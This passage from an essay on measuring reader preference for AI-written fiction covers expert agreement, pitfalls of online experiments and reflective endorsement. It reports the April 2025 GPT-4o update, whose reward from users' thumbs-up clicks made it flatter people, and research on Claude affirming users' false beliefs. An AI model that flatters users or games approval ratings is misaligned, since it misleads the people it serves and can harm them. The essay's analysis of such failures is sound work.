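The designers disagreed in 37.6 per cent of cases, and chance would have produced about 50 per cent, so

α = 1 − 0.376/0.5 = 0.248

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the designers also had to report how strongly they preferred a screen, alpha fell to 0.104.

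A panel can still be useful when alpha is low. If three quarters of the designers preferred the same screen in every pair, two designers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. A random panel of five would then side with the majority about 90 per cent of the time. But the split varies between pairs, and if it were 55 to 45, a panel of five would pick the less popular screen about 41 per cent of the time, so a different panel might well reverse the decision. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72 per cent, and much lower for login screens.

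Low agreement among experts can mean that they are careless or that each has consistent tastes. Peng and colleagues found evidence of consistent tastes. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as much data from all the designers. The designers also gave sensible reasons for their choices on the most contested pairs, such as preferring a calm or a detailed screen, or a dark or a light background.

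Hume thought no standard could settle differences like these. When designers disagree in this way, a benchmark that accepts only expert ratings as correct answers, like the one by Wu and colleagues, would treat the majority's taste as fact.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the trained writers agreed with each other about writing quality far more than the general readers did. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance, the writers' agreement was 0.41 when the AI had only instructions and 0.67 when it had been trained on an author's books, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the general readers. This fits Hume's idea that practice brings judgements together. It also fits Bourdieu's, since the writers all lived in the United States and many had attended the same few programmes.

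The low figures for general readers don't make their average worthless. If 70 per cent of them prefer a passage, the company has learned how its audience divides, even though one reader's choice is a poor predictor of the next reader's.

How a company asks its question also affects agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Their rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when based on ratings (0.697). Experts can agree that one painting is better while disagreeing about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. If the forum's editors give star ratings, they may therefore look less reliable than they are.

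Written standards can raise agreement further. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), two experts applied written standards to AI answers about the news. Their alpha was 0.72 on neutrality, and 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality. Forum AI, the company behind this work, builds such evaluations, so it has an interest in the result. It also revised the standards where experts kept disagreeing. That is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but the final agreement only measures how consistently people can apply the standards, not whether the standards are right.

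Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and the expert has long practice with feedback. Experts tend to get good at whatever their feedback measures. An editor who sees sales figures may learn to predict sales, while a student in a writing workshop learns what earns praise there. Neither necessarily finds out whether a stranger enjoyed the story.

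*Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2005) found that experts can be more reliable than the public, even about pop music. It compared national finals for the Eurovision Song Contest decided by expert juries with those decided by public vote. The juries' results depended less on things unrelated to a song's quality, such as its place in the running order. This is an advantage, because performing a song last doesn't make it better. But it doesn't show that the juries knew which song the public would enjoy.

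### What to ask the editors

The company asked its editors which version they preferred. Their preference may reflect a mix of hidden faults, novelty and personal taste, so nobody can tell what it means for readers. The company would learn more by asking them whether a story contradicts itself, whether its plot copies another story, and which phrases it repeats. Editors can point to the passages that support their answers, and anyone can check those passages.

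On questions of fact, a few experts can overrule any number of readers. An AI answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is wrong no matter how many people upvote it. Hosking and colleagues found that ordinary raters often missed factual errors in confident answers. Some expert testers at OpenAI also sensed that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off before the company released it.

Experts can also settle some questions of craft, as long as everyone agrees on what the work is meant to do. An editor can explain why a detective story gives away the murderer too early, but she has less authority to say it should have been a different kind of story.

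A good editor may predict well whether this audience will enjoy the stories, but the readers' responses show whether she was right. Their survey answers and votes have all the faults described earlier, and better samples or questions will correct some of them. Asking editors instead would avoid those faults, but it would no longer measure whether the audience enjoys the stories.

If the editors marked the new version down because its plots stop making sense in the later chapters, the company has found a problem to fix, even if readers are happy. Low marks from editors who are tired of vampires would mostly reflect the editors' own tastes.

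## When two measures disagree, how can one tell which is wrong?

The forum's readers and editors disagree about the new version, and their two results can't show whom to believe. In the formula from the first section, leaving out random error, the gap between two measures of the same story is

(C + b₁) − (C + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out C, how much people like the story, so the gap only shows the difference between the two biases. If readers score a story 20 points higher than editors do, the readers may be 20 points too generous, the editors may be 20 points too harsh, or the readers may be 10 points too generous and the editors 10 points too harsh. Both groups could also be too generous, the readers by 50 points and the editors by 30.

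To learn more, the company has to change something that should affect one of the biases but not the other bias or C. If votes are too high because voters copy each other, hiding the scores should narrow the gap between votes and survey answers. If the gap stays the same, copying probably didn't cause it.

### Rule out chance and counting errors

Two measures can disagree simply by chance. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a change to the search engine Bing seemed to improve a key measure of satisfaction. A difference that large would turn up by chance about 3 per cent of the time. When the team repeated the experiment with twice as many users, the improvement disappeared.

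In another case, two figures seemed to disagree about whether users liked a change, but both were correct. Designers moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74 per cent, but its click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times it appeared on screen, fell by 40 per cent. The rate fell because people no longer had to scroll so far to reach the block, so it appeared on screen three times as often. The page earned more money after the move.

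A third experiment added slides to a slide show on the same page, and engagement seemed to drop. The most active users had clicked so much that a filter misclassified them as robots and removed them from the data. After the team adjusted the filter, the data showed a clear increase in engagement.

When a measured effect climbs during an experiment, the climb is often what one would expect from the statistics, though a team may be tempted to conclude that users are learning to like the feature. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an effect that climbed for four days.

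### A test for each suspected error

If the gap survives these checks, the company can test the errors that the earlier sections described.

| Disagreement | Suspected cause | Test | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes favour a story, but a random sample of readers doesn't | Voters copy the score | Hide scores and shuffle the order for a random half of readers | Votes in that half move towards the survey |
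| People keep returning, but say it isn't worth their time | Compulsion | Offer users a limit on their own use | Many accept it and keep it |
| People say they dislike what they go on reading | Flattering answers | Make a random half of the surveys anonymous | Anonymous answers move towards the reading logs |
| Experts prefer works that the audience doesn't | Experts follow status | Hide names, reputations and scores from a random half of the experts | Their ratings change and the gap narrows |
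| A change raises clicks but not long-term use | Novelty | Separate the first visit from later ones | The gain disappears after the first visit |
| Users' ratings rise, but testers are uneasy | Training has taught the system to please raters | Retrain without the ratings, and count the suspected fault in both versions | The fault is rarer without them |
| Any of these | The measures capture different things | Correct the errors above, then ask the same people about both things | The gap remains, and people give different answers to the two questions |

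Dmitriev and colleagues used the novelty test on Microsoft's Edge browser. The browser showed some users a one-time hint that they could add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07 per cent. When the team analysed the visits separately, it found a large increase on the visit when people saw the hint and no detectable change afterwards, so the overall rise was little evidence of lasting use.

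Most of these tests assign people at random because comparing groups can mislead when the change being tested affects who is in each group, as happened in another Bing experiment. The team was testing a new way of ranking results, and it divided users into those who had seen a certain kind of extra link and those who hadn't. Visits per user rose in both groups but not overall, because the new ranking had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the group they left and more active than the group they joined, so both averages rose although nobody's habits had changed. The forum could make the same mistake by comparing voters with non-voters if the new version changes who votes.

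The company can usually learn more from a positive result than from a negative one. A reader who accepts a limit has shown that she wants help to read less, but one who refuses may not have noticed how much she reads. Similarly, answers that stay the same in an anonymous survey may still be flattering.

A test can also change how much readers like a story, even though it is supposed to leave that unchanged. Part of the pleasure of a popular story may be knowing that everyone else is reading it. If so, hiding the score would lower the votes even if they had accurately reflected how much readers liked the story. The forum could avoid this by hiding the score until readers finish the story, then showing it to only half of them before they vote. Any difference the score made to their votes would not come from how much they enjoyed the story while reading it.

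### When neither measure is wrong

Bing explains on its blog why it needs both trained judges and experiments on live users. When someone types a few letters that could mean either the state of Florida or the rapper Flo Rida, judges have trouble guessing which one the searcher meant. But a judge who compares two pages can see that one is slightly better, while a searcher who lands on the worse page may still find what she needs and never learn that there was a better one.

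Here judges and searchers should disagree most on ambiguous searches and on pages with faults that are hard to notice. If one group were just careless, the disagreements would be scattered over all kinds of searches.

Each measure should also predict something the other doesn't. On the forum, readers' ratings might predict which authors they later follow, while the editors' ratings might predict what a second panel of editors thinks of the same stories. If the editors' ratings predicted neither, they would look more like noise than a measure of something else.

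Finally, the company can ask the same readers whether they enjoyed a story and whether it was well written. Many will answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

"They measure different things" is also a convenient excuse for a faulty measure, so it makes sense to test the specific errors first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

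According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), none of the hands-on tests explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override these hands-on checks.

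That is easier to say in hindsight. How much a tester's unease is worth depends on how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers are uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. The chance that an update is bad, given that the testers are uneasy, is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23 per cent

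With these invented figures, the update would probably still be fine, but the risk would have more than doubled. That is a good reason to spend a few days finding out what bothers the testers.

OpenAI also had a reason to doubt the A/B test before seeing any results. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company's A/B tests use the same kind of clicks, along with side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The test was therefore not fully independent of the training. If training had taught the model to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up, the flattery would have appeared as an improvement in the test.

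Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that by the weekend, people were complaining that ChatGPT praised them too much and at the wrong moments. On Sunday, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

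The number of complaints could not have settled the matter, because neither people who complain in public nor people who vote are a random sample. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures showing that users' ratings had fallen. The complaints were persuasive because they came with examples. Anyone could read the answers and see that they were flattering, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The decisive evidence was therefore the model's own answers, judged against an existing OpenAI rule.

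The explanation for the error came afterwards and changed within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including the thumbs reward and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

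This would explain why the ratings were misleading, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. OpenAI could have tested the explanation by retraining the update without the thumbs reward and then counting the flattering answers. Neither account reports such a test.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users try models early, and to announce even subtle changes. It has kept the last promise at least once, announcing a change to the default personality of a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, in its *Model Release Notes* for January 2026. The notes don't show whether a tester's misgivings could have stopped the change.

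A test for sycophancy checks for the fault directly. The first account promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is less reassuring if satisfaction means return visits, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to go back to a chatbot that flattered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *New York Times* report that daily and weekly return rates had already become the decisive measures of ChatGPT's success. According to the same report, managers overrode an internal team that had warned about sycophancy in a planned update. If that is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its accounts suggest, and tracking a longer-term measure had not prevented the fault.

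The users in the A/B test may have been right about what they liked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought the older model back for paying subscribers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*, quotes the company's explanation that some of them preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Fortune (2026) reports more protests before the model was retired in February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. That share understates its appeal, because most users could no longer choose it.

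These people's loyalty makes it plausible that the thumbs-up clicks were a fair measure of what people enjoyed, though they were not defending the April update, which had lasted only a few days. But the clicks were a bad measure of whether the model met OpenAI's standards or was good for its users. The lawsuits that Harrison Dupré describes allege that GPT-4o drew some people into delusions and suicide.

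### Bing's profitable bug

Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft describe an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor results. The number of different searches per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 per cent. The bug therefore looked like a success by the two main long-term goals of Bing's executives, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

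In this case, the search results were known to have got worse, yet the figures improved. People who don't find what they want search again, and they click on more ads because the ads look better next to bad results.

To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches per month into three parts:

searches = users × (sessions / user) × (searches / session)

A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the number of users depends on how many people the company assigns to each version, so it can't show which version is better. Searches per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people have to work harder to find an answer, and a fall may mean that they have given up. The remaining measure, sessions per user, should rise if the search engine is good, because satisfied people come back more often.

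Suppose people normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each, or 20 searches. With the bug, they have 9.8 sessions with 2.3 searches in each, or about 22.5. Total searches rise by almost 13 per cent, even though people have begun to visit less often.

Those figures are invented, because Kohavi and colleagues give none for sessions in the buggy experiment. They argued for sessions per user because they understood how poor results lead to more searches, not because they had seen sessions fall.

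A stronger test is to make a service worse on purpose and see which measures reflect the decline. Song, Shi and Fu, then at Microsoft, did this on a large search engine and described the results in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013). For 47 days in early 2011, they gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, inferior ranking of results.

Sessions per user went up for the first three days. The total then began to fall behind, but the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Searches per session gave a clear signal on the first day, rising from 3.57 to 3.66. Sessions per user was the better measure in the long run but was misleading at first, so a company that had judged the experiment after three days might have kept the worse ranking.

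The average loss was also tiny: people used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days with the worse ranking and 4.515 days with the normal one. But many searches still had the same top results, so Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 users who had seen badly damaged results after the third week. Their daily sessions fell by about 5 per cent in the first few days and by as much as 20 per cent later. They also used the engine more for easy searches, such as the name of a site they already knew. Song and colleagues conclude that these people no longer trusted it with harder questions.

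Microsoft now uses sessions per user to check newer measures. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) developed one such measure in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, because AI-written answers let people find what they want without clicking. Trained judges watched recordings of searches and decided whether each had succeeded. The researchers then trained a model to predict those verdicts from behaviour such as scrolling and rewording. In a sample that included extra difficult sessions, the judges counted 53.2 per cent of the searches without a click as successes.

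Hwang and colleagues compared the new measure with sessions per user in 12 experiments where sessions had clearly moved. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one. In the other four, the new measure showed no clear change. They treated sessions as the truth for this comparison, but they say agreement doesn't prove either measure captures satisfaction.

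The team handles individual experiments more cautiously. In one, a new ranking got more clicks, but the model predicted fewer successful searches among those without a click. Based on clicks alone, the change would have looked like a clear gain. The team investigated further instead of launching or rejecting it. When measures conflict, specialists examine what the change did to the page and how that could have affected each figure, rather than assuming the new measure is right.

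In both the Bing and GPT-4o cases, the evidence that settled the disagreement came from outside the conflicting measures. Microsoft knew that a bug had made its search results worse, and OpenAI could read its model's answers.

### The forum's survey and its editors

The forum can start with its return visits, which may not conflict with the other measure at all. The figure is probably flat because the forum has too few readers or hasn't waited long enough to detect a change. In one MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, page views rose by 0.5 per cent, which would matter to a business of that size, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect any change below 7.8 per cent. Song and colleagues needed almost two weeks and 2.2 million users to detect the effect of a ranking that they knew to be worse.

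Suppose 60 per cent of surveyed readers prefer the new version, but the editors choose it only 35 per cent of the time.

Politeness about every story can't be the cause, because that bias cancels out. Embarrassment could matter if the new version writes more vampire romances, but then readers would be hiding some of their enjoyment, and anonymous surveys would widen the gap.

A more likely explanation is that readers in the survey copy the scores they can see. The company trained the new version to win votes, so its stories have higher scores. When the company repeats the survey with the scores hidden, support for the new version falls from 60 to 55 per cent.

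The editors also knew which stories came from the newer model and may have looked down on it. When the versions were unlabelled, they chose the newer model's stories 45 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent. The gap is now 10 points. Both groups were partly wrong, but the editors were more wrong.

The editors still complain that the new version's plots contradict themselves in the later chapters. The company can repair the contradictions in a copy of each story, change nothing else, and randomly give each reader either the original or the repaired version. If readers rate the repaired versions higher, the contradictions were reducing their enjoyment, whether or not they had noticed them. The editors would then have found a problem that the survey did not detect.

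If the ratings are the same, the survey may be too crude to detect the difference. To find out, the company can use Song and colleagues' method and give a few willing readers a story with a chapter missing. If the missing chapter lowers their ratings but the repairs don't change them, these readers probably don't care much about contradictions, while the editors do. The last 10 points would then reflect what each group wants from a story, and neither measure would be wrong.

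## Is what people endorse on reflection the real standard?

Readers and editors can want different things from a story, and so can the same reader at different times. The forum's late-night reader races through a serial that she might, on reflection, prefer to read a little at a time. Many people would say the forum should serve this considered preference.

Stated precisely, the proposal is that an audience prefers whatever its members would approve of after informed and unhurried thought. Such approval is reflective endorsement. In the formula from the first section, C stood for how much readers like a story. The proposal replaces it with R, the approval a reader would give if she knew the relevant facts, had time to think and was free of any sudden craving. Few readers ever think about a story that carefully, so a company has to estimate R, for example with a questionnaire. Then

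answer = R + b + e

where b and e are the recurring and random errors, as before. R may be the right thing to aim for even if every questionnaire measures it badly.

### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined three drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on some other desire. Another is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

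All three take the drug, so we can't tell them apart from a record of their behaviour. Similarly, three readers might each read six instalments in an evening, one wishing she could stop, one delighted, and one who has never thought about it. The forum's logs would show the same activity for all three, but only the delighted reader clearly endorses spending the evening that way.

Frankfurt was trying to explain free will, not what is good for people. A desire about a desire can also rest on a mistake. Someone may be content with her wish to follow a chatbot's medical advice because she doesn't know the advice is wrong. Informed-desire accounts deal with this case. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin argued that people's lives go better when they get the things they would want if they appreciated what those things were really like.

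Peter Railton gave an example in *Moral Realism*, published the same year. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids instead.

Railton asks what the informed person would want his actual, uninformed self to want. This matters for fiction because a reader who already knows who committed the murder has less reason to read the detective story, but she can still recommend it to her uninformed self.

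The proposal seems to repair two faults in the earlier measures. Compulsive reading no longer counts in a story's favour, because the reader wouldn't approve of it. A hasty upvote counts only if she would stand by it after finishing the story and learning whatever matters about it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many people believed that a flattering chatbot was being objective, and they might have rated it lower had they known it wasn't. The reader also keeps her authority, because Railton's adviser is the reader herself with better information, whereas Mill's judges and the forum's editors are other people.

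### Documentaries that wait on the shelf

A choice made in advance might come closer to R than one made on the spot. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) compared the two using records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers listed the films they wanted, and each time they returned a disc, the company sent the next available film on their list. They could keep three films at home at a time and paid no late fees, so they chose once when they made the list and again when they picked a film to watch.

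The researchers distinguished "should" films, which mostly offer long-term benefits, from "want" films, which mostly offer immediate pleasure. They had 145 American volunteers rate films on both scales, and used the ratings of 500 films to predict scores for the rest of Quickflix's library from features such as genre and age. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, scored as the most extreme "should" film, and *Alien vs. Predator* was near the other end.

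They then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. By their estimate, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half, or 17 per cent, longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When the first of two films rented was the more worthy, customers returned the second one first in 13.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the first was the less worthy.

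These differences are small. When Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, 55 per cent leaned in the predicted direction and 45 per cent the other way. The records also show only when a disc left the warehouse and when it came back. A customer could have watched the documentary on the first evening and forgotten to post it, or returned it unwatched.

Liking documentaries more probably doesn't explain why people keep them longer, because customers rented "should" films less often and the effect was over 30 per cent larger among the 200 most popular titles. People may instead sensibly hold on to a serious film until they are in the mood for one. Milkman and colleagues doubt this because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, and people have no reason to unlearn a sensible habit. They estimate that the effect was about 38 per cent smaller for a customer who had made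 one standard deviation more rentals. But experienced customers may have become better at predicting their moods. In a separate survey of 121 people who had rented DVDs, 64.5 per cent said they had watched the "want" film first because it was more appealing at the time, and 31.4 per cent said they were saving the other for the right mood.

The rentals show that a choice can depend on when people make it, but not that the earlier choice was the reflective one. Adding a film to a list takes little thought, and someone who comes home exhausted on a Friday knows how tired she is, which she didn't know when she made the list. Still, experienced customers kept ordering "should" films, though one might expect them to have stopped if they had decided that they never really wanted them.

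### Articles people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender built for what people say they would ideally want. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used these ratings to train models that predict both kinds of preference.

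In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reported how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The system then recommended one of ten further articles. Depending on the participant's group, it chose the article she would actually want most, the one she would ideally want most, or one at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or opt for a random article instead, but everyone then had to read the recommended article so that the two groups' reactions would be comparable.

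For some people both models picked the same article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom they differed. Except in the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
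| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company would choose the first system if it judged by clicks or enjoyment, and the second if it asked whether people's time was well spent. People also said they were slightly more likely to return to the "ideal" service, so a company might be able to serve its readers' ideals without losing return visits. But that difference was small, and nobody had to come back or pay anything.

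The second column barely measures reflective endorsement. Participants in the training study gave their "ideal" ratings by moving a slider after seeing a post but before reading the article, so their judgments were hurried and uninformed. The answer about time well spent is better evidence because participants gave it after reading, though only just after. The "ideal" system was more likely to pick an article of personal finance tips, while the "actual" system was more likely to pick one about a paternity scandal. A reader may say that the finance tips left her better off because finance tips are supposed to do that, whether or not she saved any money.

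Khambatta and colleagues also picked the ten articles because they produced large gaps between the two kinds of preference, so an ordinary news feed would probably show a smaller conflict. The trade was also unusually favourable to ideals. Based on the training data, people who received the "ideal" article instead of the "actual" one would lose about 4 points of actual wanting and gain about 15 points of ideal wanting. A company with other articles might have to give up more enjoyment for the same gain.

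### A thumbs-up now, regret later

If people reflect only after they have acted, their regrets may show what they would have endorsed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for regret in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They focused on conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not her own, or act against her values. These three risks are close to what reflective endorsement is meant to exclude.

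A language model classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Some carried a moderate or severe risk of one of these harms, for example because Claude confirmed a user's suspicions or wrote all her messages to a partner. For each kind of risk, users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of these conversations than of rated conversations overall.

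Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of such misguided actions or value judgements got far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which people had come to believe something false still got more than average. Most of the people in this second group expressed continued belief rather than regret.

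The study looks for signs of regret only in the conversation that the user rated, so it cannot show whether users approved at first and regretted it later. The rating applies to the whole conversation, and someone who has just told Claude that its message ruined her relationship will naturally press thumbs-down. The ratings and the regret therefore agree partly because they record the same moment of disappointment. People who felt regret a month later and never mentioned it to Claude count as satisfied.

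The classifier is also imprecise. Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so confusing mild with moderate would still count as agreement. There is also no way to tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 2,000 showed signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,500 showed signs of a misguided action. The researchers expect the true rates to be higher.

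Regret is also flawed evidence. Many of the messages in these conversations led to rejection or a quarrel, so some users may have regretted the outcome rather than the message. They might have been happy to call the same words their own if those words had won somebody over. People also rarely regret missing what they never saw. A reader may regret spending an evening on a bad serial without knowing that the forum never showed her an excellent novel.

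Regret also depends on finding out about the mistake. The users who adopted false beliefs didn't know they were wrong, so a delayed survey would fail for them in the same way as the thumbs-up unless they had since learned of their mistake.

### Could anyone compare all the options?

Railton's adviser has to know what each option would be like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that one person could know this about very different lives. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community, for example, is not knowing any other life. An adviser who has already lived other lives can't experience that one as its members do. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to compare them all from a single point of view, and each life would have given her a different one.

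Connie Rosati raised a further problem, about authority, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A reader who had absorbed all this information would have changed so much that the original reader might reasonably ask why she should take the informed reader's advice. The adviser was supposed to be the reader herself, but after such a change she starts to resemble another expert.

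The forum can avoid much of this by asking readers to compare stories rather than whole lives. Each reader can read a story from each version of the model and say which she would choose again. If half the readers start with the new version and half with the old, the order will matter less. The forum can also give her only information she would already accept as relevant, such as how long she read and how tired she felt the next day. Because she is still recognisably the same person, the advice is her own.

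This reply works for comparing single evenings, but not for comparing decades of reading. Whether a reader would have been better off spending ten years on experimental fiction instead of vampire romances depends on who she would have become. Either version of her might approve of her own history, and comparisons between evenings don't add up to an answer.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

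The argument so far has assumed that the reader has a considered preference hidden by haste or ignorance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject that assumption. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and although psychologists can explain how the shell works, nobody has explained how the agent forms its preferences.

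In a 1990 experiment, students put a value on a coffee mug. One group chose between a mug and various sums of money. Another group received a mug and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. People seem to feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. That explains the difference, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

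Another of their examples is a 1998 experiment in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, even though the delivery time was the same. How they felt when choosing affected their choice despite the week's delay. The forum would have the same problem if it asked readers what they wanted to read next week, once at midnight and again at noon.

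Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two selves and treat the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. Infante and colleagues argue that nothing in psychology guarantees that such a self exists or, if it does, that its preferences would be settled.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, answers that reflective preferences can be the preferences a person would have if her attitudes were consistent, which doesn't require a perfectly rational agent hidden inside her. He discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge. If she were consistent, she would prefer fruit to cake, and one can work this out from attitudes she already has.

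This is a good reply when most of a person's attitudes agree, but it doesn't help much with the mug. A consistent student would give the same price whether choosing or selling, but consistency doesn't determine whether that price is $3, $7 or something in between.

R may therefore be a range rather than a number. After thinking it over, the forum's reader might reject both an evening of eight instalments and giving up the serial, but have no settled view on whether two or four is better. The company could then use R to turn down a version that keeps her there for eight, but not to choose between two and four. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly clear, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. On the forum, a story that loses its last page would be a similar case.

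### Approval that the system has created

The forum may have created a reader's preference even if that preference is settled and survives any amount of thought. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. People stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing the change. If the forum's model gradually stops writing long, quiet novels, readers who once loved them may sincerely come to find them dull, and more time to think won't necessarily bring the old taste back.

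Research described by Facebook (2021) shows that, for certain user behaviours, recommenders can also amplify preferences people already have. In an experiment to reduce exposure to problematic content, overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. So at least some of that exposure wasn't needed to keep people active, although the rise doesn't show whether their tastes changed back.

This is a deeper problem than a biased survey. The comparison in the first section assumed that both versions of the forum's model faced an audience with the same tastes. Suppose instead that the company gives serials to one random group of readers and self-contained stories to another for six months. It then asks everyone, with all the time and information they could want, which kinds of story they approve of:

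| What readers had received | Approve of serials | Approve of self-contained stories |
|---|---|---|
| Serials | 70% | 50% |
| Self-contained stories | 50% | 70% |

Each group of readers prefers the kind of story it has grown used to. If the company had published only serials, it would have found that its audience prefers them by 20 points, and the survey would have been accurate. The system has changed R itself, so the error term b can be zero in every cell.

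Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas a learned taste lasts. The company could swap the two groups' stories for a month and ask again. If the serial readers quickly came to prefer self-contained stories, their earlier preference would look like adjustment to what was available. But they might also just have adjusted to the new stories.

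Another reply changes the definition so that the reader must also approve of how she came by the preference. Someone who learned to enjoy slow novels from a patient teacher usually doesn't mind knowing that. A reader might feel differently if she found out the company had tuned its cliffhangers to keep her anxious. This distinction seems right because it doesn't require tastes free of influence, which nobody has. But a thorough enough system could still teach people to approve of being shaped. The company can best guard against this by keeping some readers away from the new version altogether and asking them as well.

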